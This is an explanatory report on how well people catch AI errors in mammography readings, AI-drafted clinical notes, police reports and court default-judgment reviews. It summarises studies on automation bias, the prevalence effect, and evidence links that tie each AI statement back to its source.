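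One possible explanation is that experienced readers are good at dismissing false marks. Another is that they recalled fewer women in the second round, which would both lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Everyone read the cases without AI first, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second reading.

The eye tracker recorded fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. On the healthy mammograms that the AI falsely marked, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. Correct AI suggestions did not change these measures. Taib and colleagues interpret the lower fixation rate as reduced search effort.

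These differences are small. Over a 25-second reading, the difference in rate amounts to less than one fixation. The lower rate also doesn't show whether readers never looked at the cancer or looked at it and dismissed it, a distinction that Waite and colleagues draw. So the fall in sensitivity is stronger evidence that there is a problem than the gaze data are of its cause.

The researchers call the work a pilot and acknowledge that they used one company's software, few healthy cases without marks, and readers with little experience of AI. The AI was wrong on 28 of 60 cases. The result suggests that experienced readers can miss cancers they would have found without AI, but 39% is not an estimate of their detection rate in ordinary screening.

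### Where readers look when the AI is right

A larger eye-tracking study from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands found that AI made radiologists more accurate. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case. This probability rose from 0.93 without AI to 0.97 with it. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but either change could be due to chance.

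With AI, the radiologists' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, while the time they spent on the area containing the lesion rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which it is if the AI has marked the right place, but a cancer elsewhere gets less attention. The Dutch and British results are therefore compatible, since Gommers and colleagues report averages across all their cases, while Taib and colleagues separated out the cases where the AI was wrong.

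People focused on one task can miss even a large object. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* cites an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it.

### Reviewing AI-drafted reports

In the mammography studies, the AI marked images or suggested a category. A draft report contains many more statements, each of which may be wrong.

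*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test with planted errors. Three readers, two of them still in training, reported on 20 chest CT scans, sometimes starting from a normal template and sometimes from a simulated AI draft. The researchers used the language model GPT-4 to write the drafts and to plant one to three errors in half of them. An independent radiologist then counted clinically significant errors in the signed reports. Reports averaged 0.27 such errors with AI drafts and 0.38 with templates, a difference that could be due to chance.

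The averages work out to about eight significant errors across the 30 reports that began as AI drafts. If half of those drafts contained planted errors, the readers faced between 15 and 45 planted errors. They probably corrected many, but some may have been too minor to count as significant, and the paper doesn't report the share that readers caught. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, whether or not it was real, which would draw attention to an invented finding but not to a missing one.

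*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prospective trial in three Chinese hospitals that used real AI drafts. Two junior radiologists reported separately on each of 296 patients' chest X-rays, one with an AI draft and one without. Evaluators gave the AI-assisted reports an average quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for the others. At least three evaluators preferred the AI-assisted report in 54.3% of cases.

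This is good evidence that drafts can improve junior radiologists' reports. But the scores combine good and bad drafts, so they don't measure how often the juniors corrected a wrong one. A senior radiologist also reviewed and finalised the reports before clinical use, a second check that many proposed uses of AI drafts would lack.

Another experiment lets us compare readers who had an AI's help with the AI alone. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025), two medical students and six radiologists in training reported on 35 chest X-rays. The researchers measured agreement with the majority verdict of six experts using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The readers scored 0.58 when writing freely, 0.60 with an empty form and 0.71 with a form the AI had filled in.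 The AI's answers alone scored 0.81.

The AI helped the readers, but on balance their changes to its answers moved the reports further from the experts' verdict. The readers may have corrected some errors but introduced more. More experienced radiologists might do better, and the AI had the advantage of training on X-rays from the same hospital.

### How accuracy can rise while error detection falls

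An invented example shows how AI can make readers more accurate overall but worse at finding its errors. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 images and gets 900 right. Readers working alone are right on 85% of those 900 and on 70% of the 100 that the AI gets wrong. When they see the AI's answers, they are right on 95% of the 900 but only 40% of the 100.

| | Correct where AI is right | Correct where AI is wrong | All correct |
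|---|---|---|---|
| Readers alone | 765 | 70 | 835 |
| Readers with AI | 855 | 40 | 895 |
| AI alone | 900 | 0 | 900 |

The readers' overall accuracy rises from 83.5% to 89.5%, while the share of the AI's errors they detect falls from 70% to 40%. The drop in detection has little effect on overall accuracy because the AI is usually right. In this example, the readers do slightly worse than the AI alone, since they correct 40 of its errors but change 45 of its correct answers to wrong ones.

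AI help raises readers' average accuracy as long as the AI's error rate is below *g*/(*g* + *l*), where *g* is the readers' gain in accuracy when the AI is right and *l* is their loss when it is wrong. Here the gain is 10 percentage points and the loss is 30, so the limit is 25%. An experiment that sets the AI's error rate at 30% could therefore find that AI help lowers accuracy, while a study of the same readers with a better AI finds that it raises accuracy.

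Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found a similar split in real readings. Three Swedish radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and then with it. Two of the three read each mammogram, and a discussion settled any case that either had flagged. With AI, they cleared 326 healthy women instead of 255 but found 284 cancers instead of 307, so the total number of correct decisions rose from 562 to 610.

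The AI mainly led the radiologists to clear cases. They changed 168 individual readings from positive to negative and only six from negative to positive. Of those 168 readings, 57 were of cancers. The radiologists were more likely to dismiss a subtle sign, such as a distortion in the tissue, than an obvious one. The researchers had set the AI's threshold for ordinary screening, where few women have cancer, and the radiologists moved towards its lower recall rate.

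Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a missed cancer matters compared with an unnecessary recall. AI also does not always raise the average. Allegretto reports in *AI mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* that a tool used in routine American practice did not significantly change cancer detection or recall.

Low rates of harm in some studies also depend on what the researchers count. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which eight pathologists diagnosed cases with and without AI. In just 12 observations (0.2%), a correct diagnosis became wrong because the pathologist adopted the AI's error. The denominator includes cases where the AI was right, so there was no error to adopt.

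The trial also shows that agreeing with a wrong AI diagnosis doesn't prove automation bias. Pathologists using AI matched its wrong diagnosis in 93 observations, but in 81 of these the diagnosis without AI had also been wrong. Some cases are hard for both people and machines, and a reviewer may get them wrong even without seeing the AI's answer.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Aubreville (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. The study found a 7% rate of automation bias, in which experts overturned a correct independent judgement after wrong AI advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

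### Rare errors are harder to find

People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This is probably because searchers who rarely find anything stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target.

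Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found that radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a working hospital. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

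The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But the radiologists believed they were reading real patients' mammograms in the clinic, which should have made them more careful there. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues observed a similar gap between the original screening radiologists, who had found 61% of the cancers, and the study's readers, who found 81% on the same mammograms without AI.

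Evans and colleagues put the normal rate of cancer in screening at about 0.3%, and the AI in the Swedish study missed 118 of 379 cancers. Together, these figures imply that a reviewer would encounter roughly one AI-missed cancer in every 1,000 examinations, compared with almost one in four in Taib's test set. Readers in ordinary practice might therefore find an even smaller share of the AI's errors than readers in the experiment did, although no study here measured this directly.

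Trust in an AI could widen the gap. Hall quotes an editorial on Taib's study in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that readers used to an AI performing well may not notice when a software update changes its performance. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of cases that represents its patients.

Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could also slip known cases into the normal workload to measure how many their radiologists miss. This seems more promising for measuring performance than for improving it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting such cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

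### Reading the image first

Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI's output. Kunar tested this order with 20 students who had no training in reading mammograms. The students searched for tumours that the researcher had added to a tenth of the images, and a red box served as the computer's mark. They missed 29% of tumours when the box appeared together with the image. When they first answered without it, then saw any box and answered again, they missed 21%, with no increase in false alarms.

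Reading first helped when the box marked the wrong place. It made no significant difference when a tumour was present but the computer showed no box, which is the situation in which Taib's readers did so badly. When the box was correct, the students missed slightly more tumours if they had answered first, perhaps because they were reluctant to change their minds. Their second look took about half a second on average, compared with 1.3 seconds for the first, so they hardly searched the image again.

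In another of Kunar's experiments, students could choose whether to see the computer's marks, and did so in only 34% of trials. They missed 32% of tumours, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but raised fewer false alarms.

The Milan results give less support to having radiologists read the image before they see the AI's advice. Radiologists followed wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it at the start, and abandoned a correct answer for it in 33.9% of cases when they saw it after their own reading. The two figures measure slightly different things, but an initial reading clearly did not stop radiologists from changing a correct answer.

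The first reading may also be less careful than one without AI. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people who expected to see the computer's marks afterwards initially searched less of the image than people without this help. They may have relied on the computer to catch what they missed. If so, when the AI also misses a cancer, the reader has not searched the image fully and gets no prompt to look again.

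An AI can make a reader more certain of an answer without changing it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their assessments after seeing the AI's output. Those who changed the category sometimes did so because the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked. Those who changed only their confidence mostly said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

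The Milan researchers suggest that radiologists record their impression before they see the AI's answer. Once biopsy or follow-up results arrive, a hospital could count how often the AI led a radiologist to correct a mistake and how often it led them to abandon a correct reading.

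## Do reviewers find errors in notes and reports made from recordings?

Radiologists check a draft against the image on the screen, while doctors checking clinical notes and officers checking police reports usually compare the draft with their memory of the event. This second kind of review is harder to measure because somebody has to go back to the recording to learn what a doctor missed in a note, whereas a biopsy can reveal a cancer that a radiologist missed. Much of the evidence therefore comes from doctors' own accounts and the edits they made.

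### Checking a draft from memory

Reviewers working from memory are better at spotting a false statement than at noticing a missing one. Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, explains this as the difference between recognition and recall. A doctor only has to recognise the error if a draft wrongly states that the patient takes methadone, but if the draft leaves out a drug allergy, the doctor has to recall it without a prompt.

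Biro tested two commercial ambient scribes. The researchers turned recordings of 11 real consultations into scripts, which were read aloud by a researcher playing the patient and a medical resident (a doctor in training) playing the physician. The residents then looked for errors in the resulting notes. They found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 drafts, and 88 of these were omissions, the kind of error that reviewers are least likely to catch from memory. The residents may have missed some omissions for the same reason, in which case the true share is higher.

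A clinician who reviews notes at the end of a session has seen several more patients by then. Biro expects this to make missing details harder to recall, though the study did not measure this. Delay could also make false statements harder to recognise. A doctor who saw three people with back pain in one afternoon may accept an invented symptom in one note because another patient had it.

Reviewers do remember things that the recording lacks. EFF notes that police officers in Anchorage have to add what they saw but didn't mention. Some of the doctors in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* try to depend less on memory by saying what they see during the visit. When a patient points to a rash, for example, the doctor says aloud that it is on the right arm.

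According to EFF, police officers who use Draft One sign an acknowledgement that they have edited the report as needed to match their recollection. An officer can sign this honestly even if the recording contradicts the report.

### Errors that physicians found in their own notes

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health in California tried an ambient scribe, which drafted 7,545 notes. The physicians assessed 356 of their own drafts (Taylor, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). The median delay between visit and assessment was 3.9 hours, but a quarter of the assessments came more than 21 hours after the visit.

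The physicians filled in a short form that asked about four kinds of error:

- An accidental omission was information that the physician would have included without the AI.
- An accidental inclusion was something from the conversation that the draft got wrong or attributed to the wrong person.
- A hallucination was something the AI made up.
- Bias was including or leaving out information in a way that might lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable patients.

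They scored the risk of each error, if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (potential for serious and imminent harm).

| Kind of error | Drafts with this error | Scored 1–3 | Scored 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 57 | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 32 | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 28 | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 | 2 |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained at least one error with a score of 4 or 5. If the other drafts were similar, the two-month pilot produced about 400 drafts with a potentially serious error.

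Omissions were more common than hallucinations, but physicians gave a high score to 22% of the hallucinations and 11% of the omissions. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on ambient scribes, cites work with a similar pattern, in which 44% of hallucinated sentences and 16.7% of omissions could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

The scores depended on each physician's judgement. A draft that wrongly listed a patient as being on methadone got a 3, while one that wrongly listed a patient as having diabetes got a 4. One physician gave a 0 to a draft that recorded advice on substance abuse the physician had never given. A score of 0 means no concern in the table, so this invented advice is not counted among the hallucinations.

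The main limitation is that the physicians could report only the errors they noticed, so the table doesn't show what share of the errors they caught. A physician may also have forgotten saying something and reported it as a hallucination. Taylor suggests that future studies have several reviewers check notes against transcripts of the recordings.

The assessments also concern drafts, so they don't show how many errors remained in the signed notes. The scribe's vendor supplied figures on editing, but could give them for only 960 individual notes. Physicians left 143 of these (14.9%) unedited. In the median note, they changed 9% of the words.

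Physicians may have read the notes they left unedited. In the assessed sample, 68% of drafts had no error that the physician scored above 0, so all 143 unedited drafts could have been fine, but they could also include some of the serious errors.

Heavy editing is just as hard to interpret. Ear, nose and throat doctors gave perfect scores to all 26 drafts they assessed, yet they changed a median of 34% of the words in the 21 of their notes that had editing data. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Much of this variation probably reflects how they like their notes written.

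### What clinicians change, and why

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians at UC Irvine Health, another Californian hospital system. They divided the changes into 713 edits and gave each one or more labels describing its content.

| Content of the edit | Share of edits |
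|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Names and other personal details | 8.8% |
| Everyday or technical wording | 7.2% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

Clinicians correct medical content as well as wording. One changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", which gives a usable dose of an epilepsy drug to take twice a day. Others changed a hospitalisation to an emergency department visit, or corrected which side of the body a problem was on. Clinicians also restored and added detail. For example, a hand surgeon replaced a general description of symptoms with measurements for each finger.

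Guo and colleagues did not have the recordings and did not check whether the draft or the edit was correct. Some edits may have introduced errors. Their sample contained only notes that clinicians had edited, so it cannot be used to estimate how often clinicians sign a wrong draft unchanged.

*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports interviews with 30 clinicians at UC Irvine Health about why they edited the drafts. Seventeen mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record. Some of the mistakes they described would be hard for someone who wasn't in the room to spot. One draft attributed a spouse's organ transplant history to the patient. In another case, a nurse came in to discuss a different patient's chemotherapy order, and the software included the discussion in the note.

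More clinicians, 25 of the 30, mentioned billing, legal protection or matching a statement's certainty to the evidence. A neurosurgeon needed the note to specify how many weeks of physical therapy the patient had tried, because insurers require this before they approve an operation. Several clinicians complained that the software turned a possible diagnosis into a definite one. They changed "due to" to "likely due to" because it was more accurate and protected them if the diagnosis turned out to be wrong.

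Drafts that are too long or informal also take up attention, and 26 of the 30 talked about making notes more professional or easier to read. A clinician can therefore spend several minutes improving a draft without checking every fact in it. An organisation that treats editing as proof of careful review would assume that this draft had been carefully checked.

### Two rounds of review in dictated notes

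O'Kane and colleagues credit human review with reducing clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) and reflect two rounds of review by different people.

The study covered 217 notes that 144 American physicians dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software transcribed each dictation, a professional medical transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. To find the errors at each stage, the researchers played every recording repeatedly, at different speeds, and made their own transcript. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change the meaning of the note and so affect the patient's future care, including through billing or legal proceedings.

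| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| From the software | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| Edited by the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| Signed by the physician | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The number of notes with a significant error fell by 121, and 106 of that drop came at the transcriptionists' stage. Transcriptionists had the audio, and they marked a blank where they couldn't make out a word. Zhou and colleagues say the physicians reviewed the text but don't mention them replaying the recording.

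Physicians reduced the remaining significant errors by about half, from 41 to 21. This is the more relevant figure for ambient scribes, because clinicians usually review the software's draft without a transcriptionist. It may underestimate the share of errors clinicians would remove from a raw draft, since the transcriptionists had already removed the easier ones. But these physicians were checking their own dictation. A scribe's draft condenses a whole conversation, so the clinician also has to judge whether the software left out something important.

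Some physicians evidently didn't read their notes closely before signing them. Sixteen signed notes (7.4%) still contained a row of question marks that the transcriptionist had left for the physician to replace with the missing word. In three of these, the missing word was clinically significant. Another signed note read "grown mass" instead of "groin mass". The median physician signed about 23 hours after the transcript came back, and some notes weren't signed for weeks or months.

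Zhou and colleagues warned that errors could increase if hospitals moved all the editing from transcriptionists to clinicians who didn't have time to review their notes adequately. Ambient scribes have brought much the same change, though with better speech recognition.

### A test with known errors

Neither Taylor's pilot nor the studies of edits used drafts that the researchers already knew to be wrong. A 2025 simulation by Biro and others did, but it used written messages instead of recorded consultations. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the simulation.

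Twenty primary care physicians each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the edits addressed the errors.

On average, the 20 physicians missed two thirds of the four erroneous drafts. Each draft was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician addressed the errors in all four. In a survey, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

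This result may not carry over to clinical notes. A doctor who held the consultation may remember something that contradicts the draft, whereas these physicians had never spoken to the patients. But they could compare each reply with the patient's message, and didn't have to remember a 20-minute conversation. Errors were also fairly frequent, at four drafts in 18. In Taylor's pilot, physicians found serious errors in about one draft in 19, and the mammography studies suggest that people miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare.

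The safety of the notes depends heavily on how many errors physicians catch. If each of the roughly 400 seriously flawed drafts in the Davis pilot contained one serious error, physicians who missed two thirds of them when signing would have let about 270 into patients' records, compared with about 40 if they missed a tenth. The physicians who filled in Taylor's form were answering direct questions about omissions and hallucinations, and may find fewer errors when they are trying to finish a note.

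### Absurd and plausible errors in police reports

In January 2026, the police department in Heber City, Utah, made international news with a report in which an officer turned into a frog. The officer's body camera had recorded the sound of a Disney film, *The Princess and the Frog*, playing in the background. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) recounts the case, citing the television station FOX 13, which traced the text to the AI tool Draft One. A sergeant told the station that the department had learned from the incident how important it is to correct AI drafts. The department kept using AI and added more review.

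SmarterArticles calls this the safest kind of error, since no sergeant would approve it and no court would believe it. The article contrasts this error with a report that a suspect reached into his waistband when he had only reached toward it. That difference could help justify a search or a shooting. The officer might notice the mistake, but only if they remember the movement that precisely, and an audio transcript wouldn't show which version was correct.

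Prosecutors have found at least one plausible error. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* describes a 2024 memo from the prosecutor's office in King County, which includes Seattle. The memo cited a Draft One report that wrongly placed an officer at a crime scene. The office decided not to accept AI-assisted narratives for the time being and warned of devastating consequences if an officer testified to such an error.

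These cases show that the software makes serious mistakes, but not how often. According to Techdirt, officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, who used Draft One had to remove irrelevant material, correct inaccuracies and add important facts that the software had missed, so they saved no time overall. Officers do find errors when they review drafts, but how many they miss is unknown, for the same reason as with doctors' edits.

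Prosecutors may not know which reports need extra scrutiny. In November 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reported that prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, had sent police agencies a warning email about the disclosure of AI use in written narratives.

### Supervisors who were not there

A police report often has a second reviewer, a supervisor who did not attend the incident and so cannot check the report against memory. The criminologist Ian Adams and his co-authors tested whether such reviewers notice a difference in AI-assisted reports. Ninety-two officers of sergeant's rank or above, who had spent an average of 21.8 years approving reports, made 354 assessments of 80 reports. Police had written 20 of the reports with Draft One, according to the ACLU's account of the study.

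The supervisors were no better than chance at telling which reports involved AI. They gave reports written with and without AI similar overall ratings, but rated the AI-assisted ones lower on accuracy. The estimated effect would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th on accuracy.

The ACLU's conclusion that experienced police managers recognise AI reports as less accurate goes further than the evidence. The study's abstract doesn't mention showing supervisors the body-camera footage, and without it they could judge only how accurate a report seemed. The statistical evidence is also modest. The difference in accuracy had a p-value of 0.038, so a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if AI made no difference. But the researchers compared six qualities, which gave them six chances to find such a gap. Unless they had singled out accuracy in advance,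 a standard correction for multiple comparisons would leave the result well short of significance.

All six estimates went against AI, but they aren't six separate pieces of evidence. The same supervisor rated all six qualities of a report, and someone who dislikes a report will tend to mark it down on everything. That makes agreement among the six more likely than the 1 in 32 chance that would apply if each were independent and equally likely to go either way.

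The approval rates are more informative about review. Supervisors approved only about 22% of the reports in each group. Adams and his co-authors point out that the AI-assisted reports were approved as often as the others, even though supervisors rated them as less complete. A supervisor may sense that a draft made from a transcript lacks what the officer saw, but only the officer can add it.

### Reviewing and remembering

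Officers may remember less of an incident if they review a report instead of writing it. In the RTI International podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Adams argues that a sergeant asked about two reports a year later will remember the one they wrote better than the one they only read. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, worries that when the defence asks an officer about a sentence at trial, the officer will answer that the AI wrote it. Both draw on experience and general research into memory, and neither cites a measurement of officers using these tools.

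If they are right, reviewing an account instead of writing it affects later checks as well as testimony, because the officer has less to rely on when a prosecutor queries a detail months later. Quinn also expects officers to check less carefully as they get used to the software. The ACLU similarly says that AI errors are just rare enough to make people complacent.

Adams would keep the tools but have officers begin with their own notes or a spoken account, use the software to turn these into clear prose, and then read and edit every sentence. This resembles the dictated report that Stanley suggests.

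Some software also prompts officers about matters such as whether they interviewed witnesses or looked for surveillance video. This makes omissions easier to catch, because officers no longer have to think of the missing item unaided. Quinn similarly used a paper sheet for car thefts that reminded officers to ask whether the owner could account for the keys or was behind on payments. Adams thinks the software prompts could be useful but knows of no evaluation of them. Officers may still ignore prompts, as some physicians did in Zhou's study when they signed 16 notes without filling in the blanks transcriptionists had left.

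## What access to the source changes

Most of the doctors and police officers in the previous section checked their drafts from memory, although the software had worked from a recording. Going back to a recording takes time because the reviewer first has to find the right passage. Evidence links remove most of that search, but they help only if the reviewer opens them and the source still exists.

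### How evidence links work

For an image, an evidence link stores the coordinates of a region's outline, and the software draws that outline on the image when the reviewer selects a sentence. A radiologist who selects "nodule in the right upper lung" can see which shadow the software labeled as a nodule. The heatmaps in the mammography experiments instead showed what had influenced the AI's output.

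Speech recognition software can timestamp each word, so a sentence in a clinical note can link to the seconds of audio it came from. The link needs to lead to the audio and not just to the transcript. If the software transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the note will match the transcript but not the audio.

In a document, the link is usually a page number and a quotation. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Mortezaagha, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) describes software that extracts details from medical articles about blood-thinning drugs. It fills in a field only when the article explicitly supports the value, and it stores the supporting sentence word for word. Nearly all the supported decisions had a sentence attached. This shows that software can produce links in bulk, but not that each sentence justifies its value or that reviewers work better with the links.

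A quotation alone may not be enough to check a number. Lonkar therefore proposes an "evidence packet" for each value that software extracts from a financial document. One of his examples is a payroll payment on a fictitious bank statement:

| Part of the packet | Payroll example |
|---|---|
| Extracted value | −480,000.00 |
| Text as printed | (480,000.00) |
| Location | A crop of the page, with coordinates |
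| Normalisation rule | Parentheses mean a negative amount |
| Place in the table | Debit column |
| Confidence | The model's score, or "unavailable" |
| Consistency check | Whether the running balance adds up |

Suppose the system records the payment as +480,000.00. The printed text shows that the system read the digits correctly, so the mistake must be in the sign. The balance falls from 2,610,250.00 to 2,130,250.00, which confirms this. The reviewer can correct the sign without searching the statement.

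Lonkar wants the packet to show the arithmetic check's result separately, so that reviewers don't miss a value with no support on the page just because the sum happens to work out. They should also be able to reject the system's interpretation without losing the original evidence. The workflow would record what they did, why they did it and how long they took. The proposal is theoretical, and Lonkar reports no trial with reviewers.

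### A trial with court files

When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can issue a default judgment, a ruling for the plaintiff without a trial. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied such cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, where companies that buy old debts sue the people who owe them. Defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases, so court staff are often the only people who check the company's paperwork.

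Court staff review as many as 30,000 requests a year, and the court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each. In that time, they have to verify more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages about 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected first.

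The researchers built an assistant that checks each requirement in several steps. It converts the file to text, retrieves the pages that seem relevant, and has a language model copy out the quotations and tables that bear on the requirement. A program looks for each quotation in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and writes an explanation that cites the remaining quotations. In one case, it reported that the company had alleged a last payment on 4 December 2022, and quoted the sentence from page 2 of the complaint. The reviewer could open that page with the passage highlighted.

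This procedure guards against invented quotations. The model can still misinterpret a real quotation, or miss evidence on a page that the software didn't retrieve.

To test the assistant, the researchers recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training designed with one of the court's attorneys. They randomly assigned each student to work alone or with the assistant. Every student reviewed 12 cases using the same checklist, with a limit of ten minutes per case. If time ran out, the website marked any unanswered requirement as satisfied. For the answer key, each case was independently examined by three trained research assistants, and the majority verdict counted as correct.

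The analysis compares 204 case reviews from each group. On average, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on each requirement, a relative gain of 6.0%. They also took 12.8 seconds less, a 25.9% reduction. Their confidence didn't change significantly.

The seven requirements need different kinds of checking. The "charge-off balance" is the amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, and the "chain of title" is the record of who has owned the debt since then.

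| Requirement | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
| Charge-off balance | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
| Chain of title | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% |
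| Judgment request matches complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |

The students' accuracy gains on the first three requirements are statistically significant, as are the five time savings between 24% and 34%. The other differences could be due to chance.

Four of the five significant time savings came on requirements where a reviewer has to search many pages for a particular fact. The agreement to the debt is usually in one place, so the assistant saved little searching there. The chain of title takes more reasoning, which the reviewer still has to do even with a link to the right page.

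### Fewer false alarms

Accuracy combines two kinds of mistake, so Worledge and colleagues also report precision and recall. Precision is the share of a group's rejections that were justified. Recall is the share of real defects that the group rejected. Two of the requirements had no defects in the sample, which leaves five:

| Requirement | Defects | Precision, alone | Precision, with assistant | Recall, alone | Recall, with assistant |
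|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 41% | 57% | 91% | 97% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 34% | 57% | 68% | 63% |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 46% | 49% | 61% | 94% |
| Charge-off balance | 14 | 30% | 57% | 79% | 86% |
| Chain of title | 6 | 12% | 21% | 50% | 50% |

At these rates, students working alone missed 22 of the 89 defects, and those with the assistant missed 14. The difference in false alarms was much larger, as students alone wrongly rejected a requirement about 128 times and those with the assistant about 70 times. Six of the eight extra defects found with the assistant involved the requirement that depends on comparing the request with the complaint. The number of defects found for the other requirements changed by two at most.

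So the assistant mainly stopped students from rejecting valid paperwork, whereas the court's problem was failing to reject defective paperwork. In a sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none on the requirements the researchers audited, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. In the trial, students working alone rejected 8 of the 11 cases with such defects, and students with the assistant rejected 9. Worledge and colleagues suggest that the assistant might help court staff more, because the students were already so ready to reject requests that they had little room to improve. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test it.

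### How much the links contributed

The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the links, because students with the assistant received a recommendation, an explanation and citations together, and no group received recommendations without citations. The assistant alone was more accurate than the unassisted students on every requirement. A student who accepted all its recommendations without opening a page would have done almost as well as the assisted group.

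In another experiment, which Worledge and colleagues cite, Nielsen and others had 206 law students work on legal complaints with AI help. When the AI highlighted passages in the complaint, students finished 30% faster with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This suggests that directing readers to the source can save time, though it doesn't show that it helps them catch more AI errors.

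Worledge and colleagues report that their students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. But assisted students sometimes relied on it too much, accepting a wrong recommendation on a requirement that unassisted students had judged correctly.

Across the seven requirements, the assistant alone made about 104 mistakes in 1,428 decisions, and the students using it made about 91. If the students caught more than half of the assistant's mistakes, they missed fewer than 52, so roughly 40 or more of their errors must have come from giving a different answer when the assistant was right. These errors offset most of the benefit of their corrections, and their small advantage over the assistant was not statistically significant.

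The students were also new to the task and used the assistant for a few hours. Court staff know the work better, but over several months they may come to trust the recommendations and stop looking at the quotations. The researchers are planning a year-long study at the court.

### What a link leaves unchecked

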